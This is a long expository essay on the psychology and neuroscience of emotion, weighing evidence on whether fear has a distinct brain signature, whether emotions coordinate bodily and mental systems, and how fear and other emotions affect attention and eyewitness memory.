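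Studying people with brain damage is a more direct way to test whether fear needs the amygdala. Lindquist and colleagues describe a person with damage to both amygdalae who reported no fear when close to snakes and spiders. Yet some people with similar damage feel fear and even panic when they breathe air enriched with carbon dioxide. The amygdala can also become less active in a threatening situation, such as when people prepare to give a speech. It evidently contributes to some kinds of fear, but fear can occur without it.

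None of this rules out a signature that consists of a combination of regions. *The brain basis of emotion* mostly concerns single regions, so it would have missed the difference between A and B in the example above. *Identifying Emotions on the Basis of Neural Activation* argues for looking again with pattern analysis for this reason. It argues that a self-contained anger module is unlikely, but that anger could still have a signature distributed across the brain.

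### Training a classifier

Kragel and LaBar (2015), in *Multivariate neural biomarkers of emotional states are categorically distinct*, reported distinct brain patterns for several emotional states. *Distributed affective space represents multiple emotion categories* extended the search to fourteen emotions, including some outside the usual basic list. Participants brought on these emotions through guided mental imagery. The paper concluded that each emotion had a distinguishable pattern, spread widely across the cortex and the structures beneath it.

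Results like these should be compared with chance, which depends on the number of options. Random guessing is right half the time with two emotions and about 7% of the time with fourteen. A classifier that labelled 30% of scans correctly when choosing among fourteen emotions would therefore do far better than chance but still get most scans wrong.

In *A distributed fMRI-based signature for the subjective experience of fear*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2021) simplified the problem by studying the strength of one emotion, fear. They showed 67 people 80 pictures, ranging from harmless to very frightening, and had them rate their fear from 1 to 5 after each one. They then trained an algorithm to predict the ratings from activity across the whole brain and tested it on people left out of the training. The algorithm correctly identified the high-fear map every time it compared a high-fear and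 a low-fear brain map from the same person, and it did so again with 20 new people.

Distinguishing high from moderate fear is harder. The table compares the new signature with one that another team developed from 31 people's brain responses to animals. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| People tested | Signature from Zhou and colleagues | Earlier animal-fear signature |
|---|---|---|
| The 67 people in the new study | 88% | 42% |
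| 20 new people, similar task | 90% | 55% |
| The 31 people in the animal study | 83% | 87% |

The earlier signature did well on its own data but no better than chance elsewhere, although it could still distinguish high fear from low. It was also built to predict how much people generally feared each kind of animal, which they had rated before the scan, rather than how afraid they felt during it. Still, its failure is a reason to be cautious about any signature that researchers have tested only on the people or task they used to build it. The newer signature worked on a different task and a different scanner.

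The whole-brain pattern's predictions correlated with people's ratings at .57, while those of an algorithm trained on the amygdala alone correlated at .26. No single network matched the whole brain. About 10,000 voxels drawn at random from across the brain predicted the ratings about as well as all the voxels, so the information seems to be widespread and highly redundant.

Zhou and colleagues also found that their fear pattern differed from the brain's response to a cue that signals an electric shock, and from a pattern for negative emotion in general. They did not compare it with patterns for anger or disgust, so they did not show that the pattern was specific to fear.

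The signature predicts fear more accurately when each prediction uses more data. When the researchers averaged each person's scans at each rating level, the predicted and actual ratings correlated at about .9 within a person. For single pictures, the correlation was about .4, so the pattern describes a single moment of fear only roughly. One likely reason for the difference is scanner noise, which averaging reduces. Another is that moments of fear differ from one another.

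### The constructionist reading

Constructionists accept that classifiers work but dispute what their success means. The two sides also overlap, as the neuroscientist Tor Wager co-wrote both the 2012 meta-analysis and the 2021 paper on the fear signature.

Barrett and Lida, in *Constructionist Approaches to Emotion in Psychology and Related Fields*, argue that much confusion comes from using a word such as "anger" both for a category and for a single instance of it. They compare emotion categories to food. Grasshoppers are food in some places and pests in others, and a dandelion can be a salad leaf, a weed or a flower. Things count as food because of how people use them, not because they all share a physical property. If fear is a category of this kind, we shouldn't expect every instance to look the same in the brain.

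In their account, the brain constructs an instance of emotion through prediction, continually using past experience to work out what signals from the body and the outside world mean and to prepare the actions and energy they call for. Lindquist and colleagues describe an earlier version with four ingredients. Core affect, the blend of valence and arousal, represents the state of the body. Conceptualisation uses memory to interpret that state in context. Emotion words group varied instances into categories, and executive attention selects among interpretations. For example, a racing heart on a dark path becomes fear when combined with memories of a mugging and the concept of fear, but before a first date it might become excitement.

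Barrett has since revised this account to treat valence and arousal as features the brain computes while making sense of the situation, rather than as raw materials it interprets. In both versions, emotions come from general-purpose processes that also produce memories and perceptions, so the same networks should take part in many emotions. The 2012 meta-analysis found this, but the finding is weaker support than it sounds, because this prediction is easier to satisfy than the prediction that each emotion has its own place in the brain. Lindquist and colleagues acknowledge that their hypothesis makes more flexible demands on the data.

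Constructionists explain why classifiers succeed by pointing out that a pattern can sort instances correctly without occurring in any of them. The table gives an invented example with three regions.

| Episode | Region A | Region B | Region C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear 1 | Active | Active | Quiet |
| Fear 2 | Active | Quiet | Active |
| Fear 3 | Quiet | Active | Active |
| Anger 1 | Active | Quiet | Quiet |
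| Anger 2 | Quiet | Active | Quiet |
| Anger 3 | Quiet | Quiet | Active |

A classifier that weights the regions equally and labels an episode as fear when at least two are active is right every time. A map of its weights would highlight all three regions for fear, although only two are active in any one episode of fear and none is active in all three episodes. *Pattern classification*, a note on the website of Barrett's book *How Emotions Are Made*, therefore warns against treating a classifier's pattern as the brain state or essence of an emotion.

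The argument shows that we cannot infer from an accurate classifier that a fixed brain state recurs in every instance of fear. It does not show that these instances have nothing in common. In the example, they share a simple feature, two active regions. If frightened people's brains had no more in common with each other than with angry people's brains, a classifier trained on some of them could not classify the rest accurately. In *A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses* (2015), Wager, Kang and colleagues, including Barrett and the psychologist Ajay Satpute, set out to find patterns that identify emotion categories across studies. They expected the patterns to arise from networks for attention, memory and other general processes.

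Appraisal theory also predicts that brain activity will vary between instances of the same emotion, so this variation does not favour constructionism over it. In Scherer's model, "fear" covers a range of appraisal results, and each result has its own effect on the body. Fear of a sudden noise and fear of failing an exam should therefore produce different brain activity, even if the brain has a dedicated mechanism for every appraisal check.

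### Different fears in the same brain

To find out how much instances of one emotion vary, researchers need to compare several kinds of it in the same people. Wang, Kragel and Satpute (2024), in *Neural Predictors of Fear Depend on the Situation*, showed 21 people clips of about 20 seconds featuring spiders, heights or social threats, and asked how afraid each clip made them. The social threats included public speaking and confrontations with the police, according to Northeastern University. For each small patch of the brain, the researchers tested whether its activity predicted fear and whether the same pattern did so in all three situations. In the great majority of patches that predicted fear, the predictive pattern depended on the situation. *Fear Related Psychophysiological Patterns are Situation and Individual Dependent* (2024) reports a similar dependence for heart and skin responses.

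This is the most direct evidence for the constructionist view, because all the participants were rating the same emotion. But with only 21 people, a shared pattern may have been too weak to detect. The clips also differed in more than the kind of fear, so a patch of the brain that processes small moving shapes might predict fear of spiders but not of heights. Most importantly, the study examined local patterns, while Zhou and colleagues used the whole brain, and a combination of regions can generalise when no single patch does. The two results are therefore compatible, and a good way to connect them would be to train a whole-brain signature on two kinds of fear and test it on the third.

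Newer work suggests that shared and specific patterns coexist. *Distinct representational properties of cues and contexts shape fear and reversal learning* (2026) examined how people learn that a cue signals a threat and then learn that it no longer does. The brain combined generalised patterns with patterns specific to a context. The specificity of patterns in the prefrontal cortex during the second stage predicted the later return of fear. Such variation lets a person learn that a dog is dangerous in one yard and harmless in another.

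The pattern a study finds can also depend on timing. Cornwell, Didier and colleagues (2025), in *A shared threat-anticipation circuit is dynamically engaged at different moments*, report that certain and uncertain threats engage the same circuit at different times. *Human brain dynamics and spatiotemporal trajectories during threat processing* reports that the brain passed through a sequence of states as a threat approached and receded. Activity in the anterior insula and cingulate cortex rose during a near miss and fell in the state that tended to follow. Averaging over such an episode would combine these two states into a pattern that occurred in neither. Two episodes could also look inconsistent only because the brain went through the same sequence at different speeds.

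### Whether scanners are too coarse

Defenders of signatures can reply that the consistent patterns exist at a scale brain imaging can't resolve. A typical fMRI voxel contains hundreds of thousands of neurons. If fear activated one group of cells in it and disgust activated another group of the same size, the voxel would look equally active in both. Scanning is also slow. The response that Zhou and colleagues measured began about four seconds after a picture appeared, and a brief appraisal could be over by then.

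Some evidence suggests that finer methods could find a distinct brain pattern for each emotion. Vytal and Hamann separated happiness from sadness by using a finer map on old data, and classifiers later found differences that region-by-region comparisons had missed. Animal studies have also traced defensive behaviour to particular circuits. But Lindquist and colleagues point out that different defensive behaviours in rats depend on different circuits. Some, such as avoiding the place where a threat appeared, do not require the amygdala. Recording from single cells might therefore reveal one pattern for freezing and another for fleeing, but no shared pattern that could be called "fear".

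Finer measurement could also reveal more variation, so resolution alone doesn't favour either side. No scan could count against the claim if it is only that an undetected signature exists somewhere. To make it testable, its defenders have to specify which cells should be active in all three of spider fear, height fear and social fear, but not in anger.

### Necessary, sufficient or neither

People can feel fear without an amygdala, so activity there is not necessary for fear. Whether a pattern across the whole brain is necessary is still unknown. Zhou and colleagues' whole-brain signature of fear did not significantly track the picture-by-picture ratings of 6 of the 67 people in the main group and 4 of the 20 in the second. Those people may have been afraid without the pattern, or their scans may have been too noisy to show it.

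Whether each emotion must have a uniform brain pattern depends partly on how emotions are defined. If fear is defined as activity in a particular circuit, that circuit must be active whenever someone is afraid. If fear is instead defined as a state of interpreting something as a threat and reorganising processing to deal with it, two different brain states could both count as fear, provided that each involves both functions. The evidence for variation therefore counts against a fixed pattern for each emotion, but not against the idea that emotions have functions.

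It is harder to show that a brain pattern is sufficient for an emotion, because researchers would have to produce the pattern and see whether the emotion follows. In the classifier studies, they only recorded patterns in people who were already responding to something or imagining it. *Decoding Spontaneous Emotional States in the Human Brain* found that emotion-specific patterns came and went in people resting in the scanner without any emotional stimulus. These people may have been having brief emotions, but the patterns could equally have occurred without any emotion. The paper also leaves open whether the patterns come from innate circuits, appraisals or construction. Electrical stimulation is closer to the right test. Stimulating the human amygdala produces a range of experiences and doesn't reliably produce fear, but the current excites many cells at once, so it can't reproduce a fine-grained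 pattern.

This evidence does not show that a consistent brain pattern is necessary or sufficient for an emotion. Finding a pattern associated with fear makes it more likely that a person is afraid, but how much more likely depends on how often the same pattern appears when the person is angry, disgusted or looking at a spider without being afraid.

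## Why many systems would change at once, and whether they do

To perform Goldenberg and Gross's second function, an emotion has to change several systems together, whatever its pattern in the brain. Several theorists have argued that any creature with many goals and a limited mind would need a mechanism to do this. They explain why such a mechanism would be useful, but we can find out whether people have one only by measuring.

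### An interrupt for a busy mind

In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, Herbert Simon (1967) noted that people can attend to only a few things at once, and treated the brain as a serial processor, which works on one or very few tasks at a time. The simplest way for such a processor to handle many goals is to queue them. A new goal waits until the person has achieved the current one, settled for a good enough result, lost patience or given up. Queueing works if goals take up only a small share of the available time and arise well before they become urgent. Hunger usually meets both conditions, because the body stores food.

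Suppose someone rehearsing a speech on a walk hears a rustle in the bushes. If their mind handled tasks strictly in order, they would finish the speech before considering a possible attacker. Simon concluded that a creature in an unpredictable world needs an interrupt system, a process that watches for trouble almost continuously while other work goes on and can push that work aside. The trouble may be a sudden event, a bodily need that is becoming critical, or an alarming association in memory.

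Simon identified this interrupt system with much of what people call emotion. An interrupt replaces the current goal with a new one and often arouses the body. He assumed that people's feelings come from this arousal. He thought interruptions were mostly useful, but that a persistent, intense stimulus could keep interrupting the response it had set off. His theory also explains why emotion fades with practice, since practice leads to fewer interruptions. A novice cyclist keeps breaking off a conversation to attend to the road, but with practice learns to talk while balancing.

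*Computationally Modeling Human Emotion* illustrates the interrupt with a recording of a rehearsal during which a dove flew in through the window. One actor backed away, readied an umbrella as a weapon and then turned to help the bird, all within about 2.6 seconds. Simon's theory accounts well for these rapid changes of goal. It accounts less well for the actors still being too worked up to rehearse once the bird was safely outside. It also doesn't explain why hearing, hunger and memory should change along with the goal, when a phone alarm can make someone switch tasks without causing any emotion.

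### A program that sets the other programs

In *Evolutionary Psychology and the Emotions*, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby (2000) argue that emotions change many systems at once because they are higher-level programs that coordinate the mind's specialised ones. In their view, natural selection shaped the specialised programs for separate problems, such as recognising faces, finding food and regulating sleep. Programs that work well individually can interfere with each other when they run together. Sleeping and fleeing from a lion, for example, require incompatible states of mind and body. On their account, emotions prevent such conflicts by switching some programs on, switching others off and adjusting the rest.

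The theory doesn't predict an emotion for every situation. For an emotion to evolve, the situation must have recurred in ancestral life, with a reliable structure and recognisable cues, and mistakes in it must have been harmful. The specialised programs must also have been ones that would interfere with each other in that situation without coordination. Where they wouldn't, the theory predicts an emotionally neutral state.

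Their main example is the fear of being stalked, which begins when someone alone at night notices signs of a human or animal predator. They list ten changes, which the table groups by system.

| System | What changes |
|---|---|
| Perception | Creaks and rustles become easier to hear, and weaker evidence is enough to prompt a response. The person looks for their child, for protectors and for a better vantage point. |
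| Goals | Safety comes first. Hunger, thirst and pain fade, along with thoughts of courtship and worries about tomorrow. |
| Memory | The person tries to recall useful facts, such as where there was a tree to climb. An actual attack may leave a lifelong mark on what they fear. |
| Inference | Places become "safe" or "dangerous", so a cupboard turns into a hiding place. The person works out from a lion's gaze whether it has seen them. |
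| Body | Adrenaline surges and blood leaves the digestive system. The heart speeds up for flight or slows down for keeping still. |
| Action | The person may hide, run, fight or become immobile. They may also look frightened, and either cry out or be unable to speak. |

These changes are more useful together. Being ready to run helps little if the person is still thinking about dinner. But the changes could occur together without anything coordinating them, because each system could respond to the rustle on its own.

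A coordinator could make it more likely that many systems respond correctly at once. Suppose ten systems each judge independently whether there is a threat, and each is right 90% of the time. All ten will be right together only about 35% of the time (0.9 to the power of ten). If one detector with the same accuracy informs all ten, they will all be right 90% of the time and all be wrong the other 10%. The advantage shrinks if the separate systems would have made the same mistakes anyway, which is likely when they depend on the same senses. Any shared assessment would have this advantage, so the calculation isn't evidence that the assessment belongs to a program for fear.

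Tooby and Cosmides (2008) present a later version of the theory in *The Evolutionary Psychology of the Emotions*. They call an emotion a "bet" on the response that worked best, on average, for our ancestors, so a harmful outburst today can't refute the theory. The claim that one program adjusts many systems at once is easier to test.

### Measuring coherence

If a single program adjusts many systems, measurements of those systems should rise and fall together during an emotion. Psychologists call this response coherence and usually study it by measuring feeling, behaviour and bodily change. In *Coherence of emotional response systems*, Mauss, Zerwas and colleagues (2024) derive three further predictions from the idea of a central mechanism: coherence should increase with the intensity of the emotion, be equally strong between every pair of systems, and be the same across emotions, people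 and contexts.

To test whether fear and heart rate rise together, it is better to check whether each person's heart speeds up as that person becomes more afraid than to check whether the people who report the most fear have the fastest hearts. Heart rate also depends on fitness, so a frightened athlete whose pulse has jumped from 50 to 80 may still have a slower heart than an unfit person at rest.

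In *The tie that binds*, Mauss, Levenson and colleagues (2005) made this kind of comparison within individuals. They tracked feelings, facial behaviour and bodily responses second by second while people watched a film that caused amusement and sadness. Feelings and facial behaviour were closely associated, but bodily responses were only modestly associated with either. Facial behaviour and bodily responses moved together more closely when people felt more intense amusement, but not when they felt more intense sadness.

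These results fit the three predictions poorly. Coherence increased with intensity for only one of the two emotions, and it was much stronger for one pair of systems than for the others. But the predictions are stricter than some of the theories behind them. Cosmides and Tooby allow that people may not notice their own emotional states, so their theory is compatible with a weak link between feeling and the body, though a weak link between behaviour and the body is more of a problem for it.

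Even that link could look weaker than it is. Suppose someone has two equally frightening encounters. Their heart slows by 10 beats a minute in the first, which calls for hiding, and speeds up by 30 in the second, which calls for running. A coordinating program may have worked perfectly both times, but the person's level of fear would not show whether their heart had slowed or sped up. This defence of the theory is fair only if the theory specifies in advance which threats should slow the heart, because otherwise any pattern of heart rates would count as coordination.

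In their later review, Mauss and colleagues take the middle position that some coherence exists but varies with the systems, emotion, person and context. Reorganisation may require no more than this, since systems can work together without all becoming more active at the same moment. James Gross, who co-wrote both the 2005 study and the 2026 account of the two functions, described emotions in 2015 as "loosely coupled changes" in experience, behaviour and physiology. Theorists who accept loose coupling still have to specify how loose it can be before there is no reorganisation left to explain.

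### An argument over 687 studies

*Discrete Emotions Predict Changes in Cognition, Judgment, Experience, Behavior, and Physiology* (Lench, Flores and Bench, 2011) combined 687 studies, with 49,473 participants, in which experimenters had induced happiness, sadness, anger or anxiety in adults. It found moderate differences between the emotions, including some among the three unpleasant ones. Changes in behaviour, experience and physiology were correlated, as one would expect if emotions organise responses across systems.

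Changes in cognition and judgement, however, were mostly not correlated with the other changes. This fits poorly with Goldenberg and Gross's account, which gives attention and decision-making a central place in the reorganisation. The correlations that did appear are only indirect evidence that changes occur together within a single episode, because a meta-analysis compares results across studies. A stronger film or a more vivid memory may have larger effects on everything.

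In *The Hundred-Year Emotion War*, Lindquist, Siegel and colleagues (2013) disputed the conclusion that emotions organise these responses, objecting that the meta-analysis had counted changes in any direction. If anger has a characteristic pattern, it should change each measure in a consistent direction, such as lowering people's estimates of risk, and the pattern should differ from anxiety's.

They also pointed out that the differences between emotions followed valence and arousal. Happiness differed from anxiety by .96 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread), from anger by .70 and from sadness by .68. Anger and anxiety, which are both unpleasant and high in arousal, differed by only .13. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of .96 means that a random member of the higher-scoring group outscores a random member of the other about 75% of the time. With a difference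 of .13, the figure is about 54%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

The table shows the comparisons among the unpleasant emotions. None of the differences in physiology or behaviour was statistically significant.

| Emotions compared | All measures | Physiology | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger and anxiety | .13 | .06 (27 studies) | .20 (5 studies) |
| Anger and sadness | .27 | .19 (14 studies) | −.18 (6 studies) |
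| Anxiety and sadness | .26 | .11 (20 studies) | −.12 (4 studies) |

People's reports of their feelings differed much more, by .24 to 1.61. Lindquist and colleagues argue that constructionism predicts this, because people can use different concepts to make sense of similar bodily states. But the evidence is limited, because four to six studies can't rule out a real difference in behaviour, and the physiological figures combine heart rate, skin conductance and other measures that need not change together. The critics themselves object to combining measures this way, and it makes a null result as hard to interpret as a positive one.

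Lench and colleagues published a reply. In their original analysis, they had already tested models based on valence, on valence with arousal, and on approach and avoidance, and found that these factors probably mattered but could not fully explain the results. Both sides agree that laboratory methods can change people's thoughts, feelings, bodies and behaviour, and the critics praised the meta-analysis for showing this.

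Much of the argument was about whether emotions differ from one another. As with brain patterns, similar results for anger and anxiety would be evidence against each having its own bodily pattern, but not against emotions reorganising processing across mind and body.

### Why coherence might look weak

Poor measurement can make strongly connected systems look almost unrelated. A person's pulse depends on breathing, posture and movement as well as emotion, and bodily responses may lag behind feelings by several seconds. If the noise in two measures is independent, statisticians can estimate its effect with a standard formula:

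observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Reliability here is the share of a measure's variation that reflects what it is supposed to measure. Suppose the true correlation between fear and its effect on the heart is .75. If ratings of fear have a reliability of .8, but only a fifth of the variation in heart rate comes from emotion, the observed correlation will be .75 × √(.8 × .2), or .30.

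Another possibility is that laboratory emotions are too weak. Someone watching a film in a chair has no reason to prepare to run. They may also hide what they feel. Mauss and colleagues describe an angry person who gives a friendly smile and whose heart rate doesn't change. Politeness could explain the smile, but it's harder to explain the steady heart rate that way.

The remaining possibility is that there is no coordinating program. Lindquist and colleagues express this disagreement as a choice between two statistical models. In one, anger is a hidden common cause of a racing heart, a lower estimate of risk and an urge to approach, so measures of these changes should correlate strongly, apart from measurement error. In the other, these changes together make up the anger and need not correlate. Social status is an example of the second model, since income and education both contribute to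 it, but a person's income can fall while their education stays the same.

Different experiments could separate the three explanations. If measurement is the problem, coherence should rise when researchers allow for delays and combine several readings from each system. They could also test their instruments on people using an exercise bike, which should make heart rate, breathing and sweating increase together. If the instruments detect coherence during exercise but not during fear, poor instruments are an unlikely explanation.

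If laboratory emotions are too weak, coherence should increase as the same person becomes more afraid. Researchers could test this, for example, by gradually bringing a snake closer to someone with a snake phobia. A correlation tends to rise when the measurements cover a wider range, even if the underlying relationship stays the same, so it would help to check whether each additional point of fear also brings a larger change in heart rate.

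Low coherence would greatly weaken the case for a coordinating program if the measures were reliable, the fear was intense, and the researchers had allowed for threats that slow the heart. High coherence would be harder to interpret, since general arousal could produce it without a program for each emotion. Intervening on one response, such as by slowing the heart with a drug, would help. This should weaken the changes in attention and action if the racing heart causes them, but leave most of them intact if fear is the common cause.

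Constructionists also need a test they could fail, since they can attribute even a consistent bodily pattern to learning. Lindquist and colleagues do offer one, saying it would count against their model if people used the concept of anger while experiencing fear. Testing this requires a way to identify which concept someone is using, beyond asking them what they feel.

### Goals without an emotion program

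Even strong coherence might not be evidence of emotion programs. The psychologist Agnes Moors argues that most behaviour and feelings, emotional or not, come from competing cycles of goal pursuit. Each cycle begins when a person detects a mismatch between a goal and the situation. The person can then act to remove the mismatch, change the goal, or reinterpret the situation as closer to the goal. The walker, who wants to be safe, might run, decide that the risk is acceptable, or conclude that the noise was only the wind.

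To choose an action, the person weighs how likely each option is to work and how much the result is worth. Suppose the walker thinks running has a 90% chance of bringing safety and shouting for help has a 60% chance. Other things being equal, they run. If they have a small child with them, running might have only a 30% chance, and they would do better to shout. Choosing to run then prepares the legs and heart. The other changes in Cosmides and Tooby's example could have a similar source, because someone whose most valuable goal is to escape has good reason to listen for footsteps, look for hiding places and forget about dinner.

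In an earlier paper, Moors and co-authors argue that this process is also more likely to produce adaptive behaviour than a separate emotional mechanism. In their view, psychologists thought some behaviour required such a mechanism because they considered too few of the person's goals. Someone who shouts at a colleague, for example, may be damaging their own career while protecting their standing in front of others. But an observer can nearly always find some goal that a piece of behaviour serves, so researchers have to identify the person's goals, and the value of each, before the person acts. Otherwise the theory could explain any behaviour after the fact.

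Its predictions can then differ from those of a program triggered by cues of danger. An experimenter could keep a threat equally frightening while making it obvious that running away won't help. The impulse to run should disappear if it comes from weighing outcomes, but persist for at least a moment if cues of danger trigger it directly.

Moors's critics doubt that goals can explain every case. *Some Reflections on the Goal-Directed Theory of Emotion* (2025) agrees that emotional episodes involve decision-making, but argues that the theory has trouble explaining some extremely positive and negative emotions. It also argues that recalcitrant emotions, which persist despite a person's better judgement, require two emotional mechanisms. For example, a tourist on a glass floor high above a city may be terrified while believing that the floor is safe.

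A defender of the goal-directed theory could reply that the tourist isn't completely certain of being safe. If a fall would be 10 million times as bad as the view is good, even a one-in-a-million chance of falling makes stepping back the better choice. But a tourist who reasoned this way should be just as frightened of an equally risky lift ride to the top. If they were calm in the lift and terrified on the glass, expected harm alone could not explain the difference, and a mechanism that responds directly to the sight of a drop would look more plausible.

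*Moors' Eliminativism Cross-Examined* (2026) says the theory's larger aim is to explain everything worth explaining about emotional behaviour through high-value goals, without the concept of emotion. The commentary rejects this view, but the view seriously challenges the idea that reorganisation is a distinctive function of emotion. One could test this idea by comparing frightened people with people who are calmly pursuing an equally urgent goal, such as a surgeon trying to stop a patient's bleeding. If the surgeon's attention narrows, hunger fades and decisions speed up in the same way, these changes are not specific to emotion. Replying that the surgeon must therefore be having an emotion would make the changes specific to emotion only by definition.

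## How emotion changes attention and memory

Goldenberg and Gross write that fear narrows attention, which could mean several things. The walker on the dark path might notice the rustle sooner than a calm person would, which psychologists call capture. The walker might also find it hard to stop listening to the bushes, which they call holding, or might take in less of everything else, such as the street lamp ahead and the bicycle coming up behind. Psychologists call the amount a person takes in at once breadth.

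Emotion can capture attention, hold it or narrow it, and these effects can occur separately. A camera flash captures attention without holding it, and the view from a mountain can hold attention without narrowing it. Evidence that threats capture attention therefore doesn't show that fear narrows it. Noticing a threat sooner also differs from needing less evidence before reacting to it, which concerns how people decide rather than what they attend to.

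### Measuring capture, holding and breadth

Spatial cueing tasks can separate how strongly a picture captures attention from how long it holds it. A picture flashes up on one side of a screen, and then a target appears on the same side or the opposite one. Suppose that after a neutral picture, people take 400 milliseconds to respond to a same-side target and 430 to an opposite-side target. If a snake picture cuts the same-side time to 385, it has captured attention more strongly than the neutral picture did. If it raises the opposite-side time to 460, it has held attention longer, so people were slower to shift to the target.

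In *Attentional biases toward threat*, Sagliano, Trojano and colleagues (2014) showed people threatening and neutral pictures for 100, 200 or 500 milliseconds. In people highly prone to anxiety, the threatening pictures captured attention at 100 milliseconds. Less anxious people had trouble shifting their attention away from the threatening pictures at 200 milliseconds, and also showed signs of avoiding them. A single score for "attention to threat" would not have distinguished these effects.

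The much more popular dot-probe task produces such a score. It shows two pictures side by side, one threatening and one neutral, and then a dot where one of them was. People who respond faster when the dot replaces the threatening picture were presumably attending to that picture, but the score doesn't show whether they looked at it first or looked at both and had trouble looking away from it.

Researchers usually measure the breadth of attention with a task that David Navon introduced in 1977. People see a large letter made of small ones, such as a large H made of small Fs, and have to say whether the display contains a T or an H. The target is sometimes the large letter and sometimes the small ones. Most people find large targets faster. If an emotion narrows attention, this advantage should shrink or reverse.

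### Anxious people and threats

Bar-Haim and colleagues combined 172 studies, with 2,263 anxious and 1,768 non-anxious people, in *Threat-related attentional bias in anxious and nonanxious individuals* (2007). Anxious people's attention favoured threats by .45 standard deviations, while non-anxious people showed no bias. The bias was similar in size for people with different anxiety disorders and anxious people without a diagnosis, and for children and adults. It appeared even when people weren't aware of seeing the threats.

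That last result is only weak evidence against the idea that emotion directs everyone's attention to danger, because the meta-analysis compared anxious people with non-anxious people, not the same people when calm and when afraid. Someone who isn't anxious is probably not frightened by a photograph of a snake in a laboratory, so we can learn little from the missing bias about how fear would affect their attention.

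Response times may also miss an attentional bias. Kappenman, Farrens and colleagues (2014), in *Behavioral and ERP measures of attentional bias to threat*, report that ordinary participants don't usually show a bias in their dot-probe response times. But the N2pc, an electrical brain response that tracks where someone is attending, shows that their attention does shift towards the threat. Their attention may have moved on by the time they press a button.

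Attention favours pleasant or rewarding things over neutral ones, as it does threats. Pool, Brosch and colleagues (2016), in *Attentional Bias for Positive Emotional Stimuli*, combined 243 studies of 9,120 healthy people and found a modest bias of .26 standard deviations. This fits the appraisal theorists' idea that an early check picks out whatever is relevant to a person, good or bad.

Dot-probe scores for individuals can be almost entirely noise, which is a more serious problem than mixing capture with holding. *Emotional information-processing correlates of positive mental health in adolescence* reports reliabilities for 448 adolescents of .02 with angry faces, .17 with happy faces and −.07 with faces in pain, where 1 would be perfect. The researchers dropped the dot-probe data from their analysis.

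A task can measure individuals this poorly and still detect a real effect across a group. Suppose, hypothetically, that anxious people are on average 10 milliseconds faster when the dot replaces the threat, and that each person's response times have a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds. With 80 trials of each kind, chance will typically move a person's score by about 16 milliseconds (100 × √(2/80)), which is more than the bias itself. Averaging over 100 people reduces the chance error to under 2 milliseconds, so the bias is easy to detect. But if people's true biases have a standard deviation of only about 5 milliseconds, the reliability of the individual scores is about .09. A true correlation of .5 between bias and anxiety would then appear as about .15, even with a perfect measure of anxiety.

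*A Pictorial Dot Probe Task to Assess Food-Related Attentional Bias in Youth* connects the problem to the reliability paradox: experiments work best when everyone in a condition responds alike, but research on individual differences needs people to respond differently. *Reliability of attention bias and attention bias variability to climate change images* therefore advises against using the dot-probe to study individuals, but says it may still suit comparisons between experimental conditions.

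The result from Bar-Haim and colleagues holds up fairly well against this criticism, because it averages over thousands of people and several kinds of task, and noise in individual scores should make a standardised difference look smaller rather than larger. Claims about which anxious people have the bias are less secure. *Dynamics of Attentional Bias to Threat in Anxious Adults* (Zvielli, Bernstein and Koster, 2014) tested 106 highly anxious people on a dot-probe with five kinds of threat, including snakes, dogs and pointed weapons. It found that 34% were biased towards threats, 20.8% away from them, and another 34% towards some kinds and away from others. The researchers ruled out several statistical artefacts, but noisy scores can easily fall on both sides of zero, so I would want the same people to show the same biases a week later before calling these patterns traits.

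### Weapons and eyewitnesses

Attention affects what people later remember. When a criminal carries a weapon, for example, witnesses tend to remember less about the rest of the scene, including the criminal's face. Psychologists call this weapon focus, and courts have a practical interest in it. *Oculomotor Examination of the Weapon Focus Effect* describes the experiment that established it, in which people watched slides of a perpetrator holding either a gun or a cheque. Those who saw the gun looked at it more than the others looked at the cheque. They also made more mistakes in describing the perpetrator and were less likely to pick him out of a set of photographs.

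Fawcett, Russell and colleagues (2013), in *Of guns and geese*, combined the research on weapon focus and found that a weapon lowered memory scores by .53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a random witness who saw no weapon would outscore one who saw a weapon about 65% of the time. The size of the effect varied with how threatening the situation was, how long witnesses saw it and how long they waited before the memory test. It didn't depend on whether the event took place in a laboratory, in a simulation or in the real world. That is reassuring, although real armed robberies may differ from unarmed ones in many ways besides the weapon.

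Whether fear causes weapon focus is less clear. A gun in a shop is both threatening and out of place, and people look at things that are out of place. *Is a knife the same as a plunger?* reports that, in two meta-analyses, harmless but unusual objects impaired memory about as much as weapons did. It also describes an experiment by Kerri Pickel in which a knitting needle impaired memory more than a knife when a man held the object, but the knife impaired memory more when a woman held it.

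Surprise alone can't explain weapon focus, because the effect is stronger when the criminal uses the weapon threateningly. In one experiment that varied threat and unusualness separately, each impaired memory independently. In Scherer's terms, people detect unusualness in the first appraisal check, which is for novelty, so some weapon focus could come from the start of an appraisal that never leads to fear.

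In *Revisiting the role of attention in the "weapon focus effect"*, Körner, Faul and Nuthmann (2023) tracked people's gaze as they watched a man commit a robbery with a gun or a mobile phone in his hand. People looked at the gun more than the phone in slide shows, but in videos the gun apparently didn't reduce the time they spent looking at the robber. Slides may exaggerate how much a gun draws attention, since viewers have little else to do while looking at a still scene.

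Fawcett, Peace and Greve (2016), in *Looking down the barrel of a gun*, consider weapon focus robust enough to guide practice, provided that investigators take into account what the witness expected to see. That seems right for detectives, who need to know how far to trust a description but not whether the witness was frightened or just surprised. It is less helpful for a theory of emotion, which needs to distinguish the two.

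### Whether good feelings widen attention

Psychologists have suspected since at least the 1950s that unpleasant emotions narrow attention. Barbara Fredrickson's broaden-and-build theory adds that pleasant emotions widen what people notice and what they feel like doing. She proposed that the resulting play, exploration and conversation gradually build skills and friendships that help people later. The theory was partly an attempt to explain the function of emotions like contentment, which don't prepare people for a particular action the way fear prepares them to flee.

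Fredrickson and Branigan tested this broadening in *Positive emotions broaden the scope of attention and thought-action repertoires* (2005). In two experiments, 104 students watched films that produced amusement, contentment, anger, anxiety or no particular emotion. In one experiment, they judged which of two figures looked more like a third. For example, they could match a triangle made of small squares with a triangle made of other shapes or with a square made of small squares. In the other, they had twenty blanks in which to write what they would like to do at that moment.

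After the pleasant films, people matched by overall shape more often and listed more things they wanted to do than after the neutral film. After the unpleasant films, they listed fewer. The paper therefore offers evidence that unpleasant emotions narrow the range of things people want to do, but not that they narrow attention.

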